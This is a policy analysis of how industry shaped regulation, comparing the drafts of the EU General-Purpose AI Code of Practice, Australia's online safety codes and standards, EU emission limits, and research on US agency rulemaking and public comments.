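The Commission published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 19 December and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March 2025. The final text followed on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The table compares five measures across all four versions.

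| Measure | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the model may add to existing risk or the developer lacks expertise | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required, with two exemptions | Softened, then mostly restored |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the mandatory list of risks | On the mandatory list, with exclusions | Optional | Off the mandatory list, but developers must look for risks to fundamental rights | Softened |
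| Risk thresholds | A tier that is "intolerable" without safeguards | An unacceptable tier for each risk, comparable between developers "where possible" | Criteria set in advance "inform" the decision to proceed | Developer proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable | Strengthened, but without a common scale |
| Publication of safety documents | Framework and reports, with redactions | The same, or similar documents such as model cards | Relevant information "where necessary" | Summaries, where necessary | Softened |
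| Copyright checks on other firms' datasets | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to get and check assurances | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No such measure | Dropped |

### Outside evaluation

In the December draft, the experts added boxes explaining what they had changed and why. Developers had objected to outside evaluation, saying that there were still few assessors, that it could become a system of official approval before release, and that it might be unnecessary and onerous. Other participants had asked for stricter testing.

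Of these objections, only the shortage of assessors concerns technical feasibility. The experts answered it by letting a developer rely on its own tests if it had searched in good faith, found no qualified assessor and explained this in its report on the model. That is better than dropping the measure, because the exemption will matter less as more assessors enter the market. But the developer runs the search, and may well find nobody if it offers too little time or money. OSHA had a similar problem in 1988, when no organisation wanted to certify the sensors on power presses.

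The experts also conceded a good deal to the other objections. Under the December draft, a developer needed outside assessors for a risk only if it could not show that its model added nothing to the danger from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. It could also reject the assessors' recommendations if it recorded the disagreement.

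The March draft strengthened the measure again by making outside assessment the general rule, and the final code kept external evaluation mandatory despite earlier talk of removing it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes the two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code and one for a developer that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The AI Act mentions independent external testing only in a recital, and only as one option. The drafters therefore asked developers for more than the Act clearly required, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers controlled the text.

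The duty may still lead to little testing. Anthropic signed the code, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got far less time than the code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as the model being similarly safe to an earlier one.

### Large-scale illegal discrimination

If many employers used the same model to rank job applicants, a bias in the model could shut one group out of a whole industry. The November draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination of this kind among six risks that every signatory would have to assess. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, wanted a broader category and thought the words "large-scale" unnecessary. The December draft kept discrimination on the mandatory list but excluded intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression.

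Google and Microsoft wanted discrimination moved to the optional risks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they argued for this in identical wording in confidential papers to EU governments. In March the drafters made this change, requiring developers to consider discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

The campaigners concluded that the two companies had coordinated their positions, though both companies may instead have copied a trade association's text. Either way, an official who heard the argument from both companies heard only one independent opinion. But the identical wording doesn't show that the argument persuaded the drafters, who had a legal reason of their own. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and much simpler programs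 can also discriminate against job applicants.

That reasoning has merit but isn't decisive. The same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites evidence that larger models can become more prejudiced against speakers of a dialect even as they understand the dialect better. If that evidence holds, the risk does grow with capability.

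The drafters also argued that other laws, including the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems, were better suited to addressing discrimination. The EU later weakened part of that argument by postponing the high-risk rules, because the code had dropped a safeguard partly in reliance on rules that do not apply yet.

The final code requires developers to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. That is stricter than the March draft, but a developer can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination.

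### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the point at which a model is too dangerous to release without better safeguards. The November draft required at least one tier of risk that would be intolerable without such safeguards. But a developer that had decided to stop could resume by presenting a cost-benefit analysis, which was a large loophole. The December draft removed any mention of resuming this way and required an unacceptable tier for every risk the developer identified.

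The wording became vaguer in March. Developers would compare a model's risks with criteria they had set in advance, and the comparison would "inform" their decision whether to go ahead. Under the final code, developers may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

The final duty is therefore firmer than the one in March, but the developer still decides what is acceptable. One developer might treat a model as too dangerous once it gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, while another might draw the line at helping a trained biologist design a new pathogen. The same model could then fail at one company and pass at the other. The December draft called for a scale that was comparable between companies where possible, to limit such differences, but the final code has no such scale.

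A common scale may not have been feasible yet. In November, the drafters asked whether any consensus on tiers was forming. According to the December draft, participants were confused about the scope and structure of the safety framework in which developers describe their thresholds, and the experts responded by adding detail.

The drafters also made the security requirements stricter during the revisions. The November draft set no specific level of protection against model theft. The December draft set a level that should stop well-resourced non-state attackers, and it encouraged developers to prepare for state attackers too. In March the drafters made this level a minimum and turned some of the encouragement into a commitment to reach higher levels. The final code has each developer define which attackers it must stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

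### Publication of safety documents

The November draft required developers to publish both their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models. Developers told the drafters that publishing the reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the Act. In December the drafters eased the measure by letting a developer publish a *model card* instead, the kind of summary that companies usually release with a model anyway. The drafters wrote that they had responded to the complaint by allowing developers to remove sensitive commercial information, but the November draft had already allowed this in nearly the same words.

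The March draft required developers to publish only information relevant to the public's understanding of the risks, and only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce them. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, complained that the draft had moved further from transparency. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, made a similar complaint in its comments, *EU AI Act*. It called the general transparency commitments "severely diminished" and regretted that the draft now discouraged developers from sharing their evaluations. Developers therefore did not all want the same code, although most of the pressure for a weaker one came from large companies.

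The final text restored the publication of summaries of frameworks and reports where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The developers' legal objection had some merit, because the Act requires them to give safety documentation to the authorities, not to publish it. Their complaint about the burden is less convincing, because a developer that has already written a report for the regulator only has to remove secrets and deal with the publicity.

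The drafters gave way even more clearly on when the AI Office would see the reports. The November draft required developers to send each report before making the decision it concerned. Developers worried that this implied official approval before release, so the December draft made the report due only when the model went on the market. Their objection was about the regulator's power, but the earlier deadline was feasible, since they were supposed to base the release decision on the report and could easily have sent it by then.

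### Copyright checks

Copyright was the most contested issue. An insider told the campaigners that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The lobby group BusinessEurope said the code would succeed or fail on its copyright chapter.

Developers train models partly on datasets they obtain from other firms. The November draft required developers to do "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for such data. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the December draft added obligations, such as trying to get assurances from the seller and judging whether they were plausible. A developer without good assurances had to check random samples of the data. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof by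 making them prove their compliance.

In March the drafters reduced this to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final code has no such measure. Its rules on lawful access cover only material that the developer's own software collects from the web. Those rules are fairly firm and, for example, forbid the software to bypass paywalls. Copyright law still applies to a dataset of pirated books compiled by somebody else, but the code doesn't require developers to check for one.

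Corporate Europe Observatory complains that between the December and March drafts, prohibitions became suggestions and "best efforts" became "reasonable efforts". The wording did weaken, but the weakening began earlier. The November draft required developers to "ensure" that they had lawful access to protected works, while the December draft required only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it. The due diligence requirement was only "reasonable" from the start. The earlier changes do not rule out company influence, since companies were also lobbying before December.

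A phrase such as "reasonable efforts" can make a large difference. Suppose a developer buys a collection of ten million texts, and a thousand of them turn out to be pirated. If it promised to ensure lawful access, it has broken its promise, but if it promised only reasonable efforts, it has probably kept its promise as long as it can show the seller's written assurance and the samples it checked. The weaker promise is sensible here, because nobody can trace the rights to every text in such a large collection and the developer depends on what the seller knows. The same phrase is much harder to justify for something the developer controls, such as sending a report on time.

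Dropping the check altogether is harder to defend on feasibility grounds. A developer can ask a seller where its data came from, and the December draft had already ruled out any duty to check each work.

### How much was industry's doing

In several cases the drafts followed what developers wanted. The December draft says the experts changed the publication measure and the date for sending reports because of providers' concerns. The campaigners' evidence on discrimination and copyright is more circumstantial, but on both issues the March draft moved in the direction the companies had asked for.

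The experts sought compromises but also rejected some of what developers wanted. The code kept outside evaluation and the duty not to release a model whose risks the developer finds unacceptable. These are among the most demanding measures in the code, and a screen that removed measures for being strict would have removed them first.

One explanation is that the experts cared more about some measures than others. Several had worked on catastrophic risks, and the measures against those risks did best. Another is that the largest developers had already promised to test for such dangers and to set thresholds in their own safety frameworks, so these parts of the code required relatively little extra work from them. Checks on discrimination and copyright would have required new work and would mainly have benefited job applicants and authors. The second explanation fits the simple model in which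 a developer counts only its own share of the benefit. The drafting record is consistent with both explanations.

The law also limited the drafters. They had a legal reason to give discrimination lower priority and to publish less, but they required outside evaluation without a clear legal reason to do so.

The drafters also gave up a way of checking compliance. The December draft proposed performance indicators for many measures, such as giving outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. In the March draft, they removed all the indicators and said not to expect any in the final code. They said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. A regulator can easily check whether a developer met a 30-day deadline, but it has to argue with the developer about whether access was adequate.

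### Why the drafters needed signatures

The developers' strongest bargaining tool was that they could refuse to sign the code. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. A civil society representative told the campaigners, "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," and thought officials wanted to give the companies just enough to get them to sign.

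The drafters had no fixed number of signatures to reach, unlike Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent, who had to win a majority of voters. Suppose that codes range in strictness from 0 to 10, and that the strictest codes five developers would sign are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 respectively. If the drafters want all five signatures, the most reluctant developer sets the limit for everyone, and the code can't be stricter than 4. If they can accept one refusal, they can go up to 6, and with two refusals, up to 7.

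The limits depend on what happens to a developer that refuses to sign. If regulators were tougher on developers outside the code, each limit might rise by 2, and the drafters could get all five signatures at 6. The limits would fall if developers expected the Commission to delay the law or enforce it gently. Developers also have an incentive to understate their limits. One that would sign at 7 gains by saying it can't go above 4, and the drafters can't check.

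Political events in early 2025 probably lowered the limits. EPRS's *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes how the Commission turned towards competitiveness and simpler rules after the EU had adopted the AI Act. A week after Meta and Google criticised the code, the commissioner responsible for technology promised that it would create no "extra burden". Euronews (2025) reported that the American government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. According to the campaigners, the government used the letter to press the EU to pause the Act's implementation. A developer that believed a pause was likely had little reason to make concessions.

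The Commission could have responded by pointing to its backstop and preparing its own common rules. Developers would then have compared the code with binding rules that they had less chance to shape. But the Commission was promising simpler rules, so it would have struggled to make that threat convincing.

### Who signed

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

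Google's doubts therefore did not mean that it would refuse to sign, while Meta did refuse, as it had indicated. It is impossible to know whether Google would also have signed the December draft. The drafters did not keep weakening the code until everyone would accept it. They kept external evaluation and went ahead without Meta, much like the drafters in the example who accept one refusal. xAI's decision suggests that at least one developer found the safety chapter easier to accept than the copyright chapter, although the drafters had already removed the check on datasets.

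The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, gain access to models, order recalls, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models were already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

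During that first year, developers who refused to sign faced very few consequences. Whether that continues depends on how the Commission treats developers outside the code. If it accepts much less proof of compliance from Meta than the code requires from Google, the signatories will learn that signing created more work for them than refusing would have. Some of them may then refuse to sign a stricter update, and the next drafters will have less leverage.

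## Industry codes and limits that a regulator can refuse

Developers could bargain over the EU's AI code because they were free not to sign it, but companies must comply with Australia's online safety codes and the EU's limits on factory emissions. Industry supplies much of the text or evidence for these rules, but a public authority can reject the result. If companies call proposals infeasible partly to bargain, they should soften those claims when the authority can credibly refuse what they offer.

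### Australia's online safety codes

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for eight parts of the online industry, such as social media, search engines and app stores. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers a code if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". She can only accept or refuse a code, like the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's school districts, and has no power to write or amend one (eSafety, 2025). If she refuses a code, however, she can write a binding standard herself.

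The first round covered the worst material, mainly child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) records that the associations submitted eight drafts in November 2022, and that on 9 February 2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told them that none was likely to qualify. In her letter about the messaging code, eSafety's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023), she also said that she intended to write a standard if she refused a code.

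The associations resubmitted all eight drafts on 31 March with what Inman Grant called "significant amendments". In May she accepted five, refused two and held back the search engine code. According to Medianet (2023), the search code had not kept up with the spread of generative AI into online search, and she registered a new version in September. eSafety's *Statement on end-to-end encryption and draft industry standards* notes that one of the six registered codes requires higher-risk social media services to detect known images of child abuse.

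The technology can hardly have changed in the seven weeks between the warning and the new drafts, so industry could evidently do more than it first offered. The count of six exaggerates the effect, though, because some of the faults were legal errors. The messaging draft, for example, protected "Australian end-users", while the Act covers anyone who uses a service in Australia, including tourists.

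### What the two refused codes lacked

One of the refused codes covered messaging, email, dating and online games. The other covered most websites and apps, including file storage such as iCloud and Google Drive. The drafts did not require important services, including file storage, email and encrypted messaging, to check for *known* material, meaning images that a specialist organisation has already verified as illegal. Software can do this by computing a digital fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and comparing it with a list of hashes of known material.

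According to eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023), the associations said they could not agree to scanning of stored files "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". Inman Grant could check part of this claim because she had legally required large companies to disclose which tools they already used. An impact analysis of the standards, published by the Office of Impact Analysis (2024), lists the companies' answers, some of which are shown in the table.

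| Service | Checks for known images | Checks for known videos | Looks for new abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft OneDrive | When users share files | No | No |
| Apple iCloud | No | No | No |
| Gmail | Yes | No | No |
| Apple iMessage (encrypted) | No | No | No |
| WhatsApp (encrypted) | Profile and group photos, and user reports | User reports | Profile and group photos, and user reports |

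Google Drive and iCloud are similar services, so scanning stored files was plainly feasible. Several of the tools are free, and eSafety put the rate of false matches for one common tool at 1 in 50 billion. But the answers support the companies on encrypted messages. Only the sender and recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, and WhatsApp checked only material that was outside the encrypted conversation or that a user had reported.

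The codes also excused some services from enforcing their own rules against illegal material if the services considered themselves unable to review it. eSafety worried that companies would judge whether they could review material by how they had already set up their services. A storage company that had built its system so that staff could not inspect files would be exempt, even if it could reasonably change the design or at least send the user a warning.

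Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed voluntary principles against online child abuse since 2020, and the February letter pointed out that the messaging draft fell short of them. Their endorsement makes it harder to believe that the companies had thought the task impossible. The shortfall does not show that they were insincere, because it is easier to endorse a broad principle than to accept a duty with fines attached.

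It is less clear why the associations let the two codes fail when they knew what would follow. They may have expected a standard no worse than the code they would otherwise have had to write. An association also needs its members' agreement, and the members that scanned nothing had the most to lose by agreeing. Some companies may have preferred to tell customers that a regulator had forced them to scan files.

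### What the regulator wrote instead

In November 2023, Inman Grant published draft standards based on the industry drafts. According to eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2023), the messaging draft dropped the blanket exemption for encrypted services, which would have to detect known material wherever technically feasible. If a provider couldn't do this, it would have to take other suitable action, such as scanning the unencrypted parts of its service, and show why detection wasn't feasible if the regulator asked.

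The regulator's draft already included an exception for infeasibility before the public consultation, and the consultation changed the exception's scope. The draft made cost a factor in deciding whether detection was *technically* feasible. According to eSafety's *Stakeholder roundtable* (2024), companies at a December meeting objected that the draft listed only economic factors, and they asked for it to state real technical limits. Child protection groups feared that the exception would let platforms do too little.

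Digital rights groups sided with the companies on encryption. John Pane, chair of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, wrote in an open letter that his group was deeply worried about the security of encrypted messages and stored files (Pane, in *EFA's open letter reconsider industry standards for RES and DIS codes*). This support made the companies' objection more credible, because the campaigners would not have paid for any of the scanning.

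The final text is eSafety's *Online Safety (Relevant Electronic Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024). The table compares it with the two earlier versions.

| Question | Industry's refused code | Regulator's draft, 2023 | Final standard, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must encrypted messaging services detect known material? | No | Yes, where technically feasible | Yes, unless this is infeasible, not reasonably practicable or would weaken encryption |
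| What must a service do if it can't? | Little, in the regulator's view | Take suitable alternative action | Take suitable alternative action |
| Who must show that detection is infeasible? | Nobody, because encrypted services were exempt | The provider, on request | The provider, in a written report on request |
| Must email services have safety staff? | No | Yes | Yes |

The final standard does not require any provider to build a new way to decrypt messages or make its encryption less effective. The companies therefore got much of what the refused code had contained on the content of encrypted messages. eSafety's *Supplementary Explanatory Statement* (2024), one of two clarifications that followed scrutiny in parliament, added that the alternative action would not require weaker encryption either.

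Still, because of the refusal, email and file storage providers must now look for known material, and an encrypted service can't simply declare itself exempt. If Inman Grant asks, the service has to report which available systems it rejected, why, and what it did instead. Providers don't have to send this report unprompted, so the protection depends on how her office uses its power to ask.

The draft standard for websites and apps also placed duties on developers of generative AI models. Several large providers and industry associations called these duties disproportionate and infeasible. In the final version, the regulator limited the duties on developers "at this stage" and removed some of those on platforms that distribute models. Consumer services with a high risk of generating illegal material stayed covered. The reasons given in the Office of Impact Analysis document are that the market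 was still developing and the government was considering broader AI rules, not that the duties were impossible to meet. A regulator with a strong backstop can therefore still drop a strict measure after developers object. The backstop didn't help in this case because the regulator was already writing the rule itself.

The backstop also failed to produce cost figures from the companies. Some said that compliance would be expensive, but none gave an estimate when the regulator asked. Her staff had to adapt British estimates instead. They put the cost of the standards at A$212 million over ten years, 57% more than the A$135 million for the refused codes. Both figures are rough and leave out foreign companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. On the theory of disclosure described earlier, the companies' silence suggests either that their costs were low or that they had never calculated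 them.

### The codes that cover AI chatbots

A second round of codes dealt with material that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children, such as pornography. They also cover AI chatbots. For example, a service whose chatbot can produce sexually explicit conversation must keep that content from children, in some cases by checking users' ages. In mid-2025, Inman Grant registered three of these codes and asked for stronger commitments in the others, including on companion chatbots. She registered the rest that September. The industry's statement, *Australia’s digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025), says these completed the set.

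She refused none of the codes this time. The associations had seen in 2023 that she would carry out her threat, and they may have offered more as a result. But the second round was also easier in one respect, because a company can check a user's age without reading private messages. A regulator who has become less demanding could also approve every code, so the lack of refusals is weak evidence by itself. However, she asked for stronger commitments, which makes that explanation less likely.

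### How the EU turns plant data into emission limits

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive bases limits for large plants, such as power stations, steelworks and chemical factories, on *best available techniques*. These are the most effective ways of preventing pollution that an industry can use under economically and technically viable conditions. A technique can qualify even if only some plants use it. Feasibility is judged for the industry as a whole, so one firm's reluctance to pay does not disqualify a technique.

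For each industry, a European Commission office in Seville convenes a technical working group of officials, companies and environmental groups. Plant operators fill in questionnaires about their equipment and emissions. The office uses the answers to draft a range of emission levels that plants achieve with the best techniques, and the group discusses the draft. National governments then vote on the conclusions, and local authorities use them to set limits in each plant's permit.

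Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten power stations report these yearly average nitrogen oxide levels, in milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas: 60, 70, 80, 90, 110, 130, 150, 180, 190 and 220. The group agrees that the first seven use the best techniques, so the range is 60 to 150. The operators of the next two argue that their equipment also qualifies and that their coal is unusually hard to burn cleanly. If the group agrees, the range becomes 60 to 190. The group could also raise the bottom of the range to 70 by deciding that the cleanest plant is a special case.

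Everyone can see that some plant has achieved 60, so an operator can't claim that no plant could. Operators can still argue about which plants are comparable, and they know the most about that. Regulators also can't use this method to set a limit that no plant has yet reached, as the United States did for vinyl chloride.

Until the directive's 2024 revision, the top of the range mattered most, because a permit normally could not set a limit above it. In the example, the two extra plants would raise the binding limit for every plant from 150 to 190.

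### The dispute over large combustion plants

In 2011, the Commission began revising the techniques for large combustion plants, mostly power stations. In a 2015 report, *Smoke and Mirrors*, Greenpeace found that 183 of the working group's 352 members, or 52%, worked for the regulated companies or their lobby groups. Greenpeace argued that the polluters were in effect writing their own limits.

The Commission's defence rests on how these groups work. The directive requires it to consult the industries concerned, and under its 2012 rules the Seville office writes the drafts and looks for consensus. The office records a member's disagreement with a conclusion, called a "split view", only if the member supports it with technical reasons and information. One person with good data should therefore count for more than 183 people with none. However, the companies also had most of the data, which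 weakens this defence.

Industry seems to have got only part of what it wanted. The final range for large existing plants that burn hard coal was 65 to 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides as a yearly average, with an upper end of 175 for those that burn lignite, a softer and dirtier coal. Both upper ends were below the directive's own minimum standard of 200. Eight governments, including those of Germany and Poland, voted against the package in April 2017. It passed because the governments in favour represented just over the required 65% of the EU's population.

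But the strict end of the range had little effect on permits. An authority could set a limit of 150 for a hard-coal plant without asking whether the plant could reach 65, and most authorities chose limits at or near the lenient end. An operator could also ask for a limit above the range if the plant's location or technical characteristics made the cost of meeting the range far greater than the environmental benefit.

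### Starting from the strictest limit

Directive 2024/1785 reversed this default. The authority must now consider the whole range and set the strictest limit the plant can achieve with the best techniques. The operator must assess whether it can meet the strict end of that range and show the best performance its plant can reach.

In the hard-coal example, an operator that wanted 150 could usually get it without argument under the old rule. Under the new rule, the discussion starts at 65. If the operator shows that its boiler can't get below 90, the limit should rise only to 90, whereas before, the operator could have used the same difficulty as an excuse for 150.

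EU countries had until July 2026 to write the change into national law, and it will affect most existing plants only when authorities next revise their permits. It is therefore too early to tell how much stricter the limits will become. Operators still know their own boilers best, and a small local authority may struggle to challenge a long technical report, though it can ask why a similar plant elsewhere does better.

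### Data, backstops and the burden of proof

| | Australian codes | EU emission limits before 2024 | EU emission limits under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the data? | Companies, but the regulator could make them disclose their tools | Operators, who supplied it to the working group | Operators, who also assess their own plants |
| What applied without agreement? | A standard written by the regulator | Older guidance and the directive's minimum limits | The authority sets the limit |
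| Who had to prove what? | At first the regulator had to find the code inadequate. Under the standard, the provider must justify an exception | An operator had to justify only a limit weaker than the whole range | An operator has to justify any limit weaker than the strict end |

In both cases, the best evidence of feasibility came from another company that was already doing what the objectors resisted. Google Drive scanned its files, and some coal plants emitted less than half as much as the range allowed. Neither system has a good way to judge measures that nobody has tried. Australia exempted scanning that would weaken encryption, and the European method leaves untried techniques out of its ranges.

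The rules that would apply if a proposal was rejected were much stronger in Australia than in Europe. If European governments had voted down the combustion package, plants would have stayed under minimum limits weaker than the new ones, so opponents had good reason to hold out. Australian companies that held out got a standard instead of a code. Industry participants at the regulator's roundtable complained that the standard went beyond the faults she had identified in the codes. The regulator could also enforce the standard directly, whereas under a code she first had to order a company to comply. This probably makes her next threat to refuse a code more persuasive.

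The Australian evidence is more direct because the drafts improved when the regulator threatened to refuse them, while the European change, which concerns the burden of proof, has yet to produce results. But the Australian evidence comes from one regulator and a handful of codes, and the drafts improved mostly where the tools already existed.

### What refusal costs

Refusing an industry code delays binding rules. The first five Australian codes took effect in December 2023. eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* lists the two standards as taking effect on 22 December 2024, almost 19 months after the refusal and about a year after the first codes. During that year, messaging and storage companies had no binding duty of this kind, and people harmed by the material suffered from the delay.

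Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how long the better rule lasts. Suppose a weak code would prevent 60 units of harm a year, and a standard would prevent 90 but start a year later. The standard catches up three years after the code would have started, when each has prevented 180. The delay is worthwhile if the rule lasts for ten years, but not if the technology changes so quickly that the regulator has to start again after two, which could well happen with AI.

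Limits can take years to take effect even when the regulator does not refuse them. The revision of the combustion limits began in 2011, and existing plants had until August 2021 to comply.

A regulator that writes its own rules can also make mistakes that industry would have caught. At the December roundtable, a participant pointed out that email companies can see little of an unsent draft, and that telecommunications law restricts what network operators may inspect. The regulator's final standards narrowed the duty to look for terrorist material in drafts and stored files. She considered about 200 issues from the consultation, so she still needed industry's knowledge even though she could refuse its text.

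Procedural mistakes can also put a strict rule at risk. Poland challenged the combustion limits in court, and in 2021 the EU's General Court annulled them because the Commission had used the wrong voting rules. Striking them down immediately would have undone a decade of work on what power stations could achieve, but the court kept them in force for up to a year while the Commission adopted them again, which it did that November.

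## Public comments and stakeholder meetings

Australia's eSafety Commissioner drafted her own standards, then asked the public to comment on them. American federal agencies make most of their detailed rules in much the same way, and they keep public records that let researchers study who took part and what changed.

### The path of a proposal

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final rule. Officials have often spent years collecting data and meeting companies before they publish a proposal, and the Act doesn't require them to record whom they talked to. The White House also reviews the most important rules, and outsiders can request meetings with its reviewers. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, found that 65% of the participants in such meetings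 represented regulated industries and 12% public interest groups.

Suppose an agency is considering a rule that would give outsiders 20 business days to test new AI models before release. Its staff call several developers, who say that 20 days is infeasible, so the published draft requires 5. Some commenters then ask for 20 days, while the developers ask for the words "where practicable". The final rule requires 5 days where practicable. Anyone who compares the draft with the final rule will see that small concession but not the larger one, from 20 days to 5, which the agency made before it published the draft.

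Restoring the 20 days is also hard. An agency that adds a demanding requirement after the comment period can face a lawsuit from companies that had no warning of it, and may have to start again with a new draft. Deleting a requirement is much less risky, so a strict option needs to be in the original draft.

Agencies sometimes skip public comment entirely. In *Access Denied*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Minovi and Choiniere (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules from six American science agencies in the first six months of the second Trump administration. The agencies took no public comments before issuing 182 of them.

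### Contacts before the draft

In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters measured what happens before a draft rule appears. They studied 90 EPA rules issued between 1994 and 2009, each of which limited toxic air pollution from one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The EPA had logged many of its early contacts for these rules, although it didn't have to. Law students sorted the log entries by date, type and sender.

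Before publishing a draft rule, the EPA had an average of 178 contacts with outsiders. About 170 were with industry, nine with state regulators, and 0.7 with public interest groups. That average means public interest groups had no contact with the agency on at least a quarter of the rules.

Around half of the industry contacts began with a formal request for information from the EPA, so those weren't lobbying in the usual sense. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to base these limits on what the cleanest plants in an industry already achieve, which it can't find out without data from the plants. One EPA official, whom Wagner and colleagues quote from earlier research, said that the agency would otherwise write "ridiculous" rules because it didn't understand what it was regulating.

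Companies can supply draft rules as well as data. A corporate official in the same research described spending about nine months on a 300-page document that contained a complete draft regulation based on the company's own practices. The company gave it to the EPA before the agency had really started work, and the official thought it had "a tremendous impact". Companies on the EU's AI standards committee can similarly offer an internal policy as the first draft of a standard.

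The EPA's log doesn't show which strict options were dropped at this stage. Wagner and colleagues could measure how unequal access was, but they couldn't determine what effect it had because they had no earlier text to compare with the published draft.

### What changes after the comments

After the EPA published draft rules, industry submitted 81% of the comments and public interest groups submitted 4%. Companies or their associations commented on every rule, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made an average of 13 changes in response. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule.

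The 83% figure is less damning than it looks, because industry also made most of the requests. The EPA's refusal rates are better evidence. It refused about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. But industry influence may not explain that gap. Public interest groups may have asked for bigger changes, and the EPA may have drafted stricter rules than it wanted because it expected to compromise. The data are also rough, because the students could not reliably tell large changes from small ones. Their agreement on the rarest category, changes that favoured public interest groups, was only 0.36, and Wagner and colleagues treated anything well below 0.75 as weak.

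Research on other agencies supports this. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. Business also had more influence when it made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little sign of a bias towards business.

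Alexander Love's *Hearing, not heeding*, in the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (2026), warns against reading too much into an agency's attention to business. When an agency issues a final rule, it adds a long explanation that cites comments and answers them. Love used text analysis to separate this explanation from the binding provisions in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, and tracked whether the provisions changed. For about two thirds of the citations, the agency did not change the binding text in response. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect the rule in court.

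An agency can cite a company ten times without making any change the company asked for. But Love's result doesn't show that the process is unbiased. The changes behind the other third of the citations may be the important ones, and a company that got what it wanted before the draft appeared needs no change afterwards. Commenters of every kind also find it easier to change a rule's wording than its substance. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made a change in response to more than half of the requests for clearer language, but did so significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy.

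None of these studies tested whether the requirements that agencies dropped would have worked. Weakening a rule may improve it, as with the 20-day test that restarts whenever a developer fixes a flaw. Courts seldom check agencies' decisions. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that they reviewed only 8% of the same 90 air toxics rules.

### Information capture

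In 2010 Wendy Wagner, the law professor who led the air toxics study, described a problem she called *information capture*. Companies can gain control over a rule through the volume and complexity of the information they send to the agency, even if all of it is true. They have no reason to keep their submissions short, and officials can't ignore a long one because a court may strike down the rule if they missed a significant point in it.

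Suppose 35 companies and associations each send 60 pages about one rule. A campaign group that wants to answer them has 2,100 pages to read, which takes an analyst 70 hours at 30 pages an hour. The EPA issued about six of these air toxics rules a year, so reading the comments on all of them would take her more than ten weeks a year. She will probably skip most of the rules, and then nobody outside industry will have examined the companies' arguments on those rules.

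Many objections to a rule's feasibility are technical and detailed. If a company spends 20 pages explaining why a filter would clog, and no independent engineer reads them, the only engineering argument in the record is the company's. An official may suspect that the argument is wrong but will struggle to defend a strict limit in court without opposing evidence. A submission may also be long because the subject is complicated, and officials often need the detail.

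### Evidence in comments on AI

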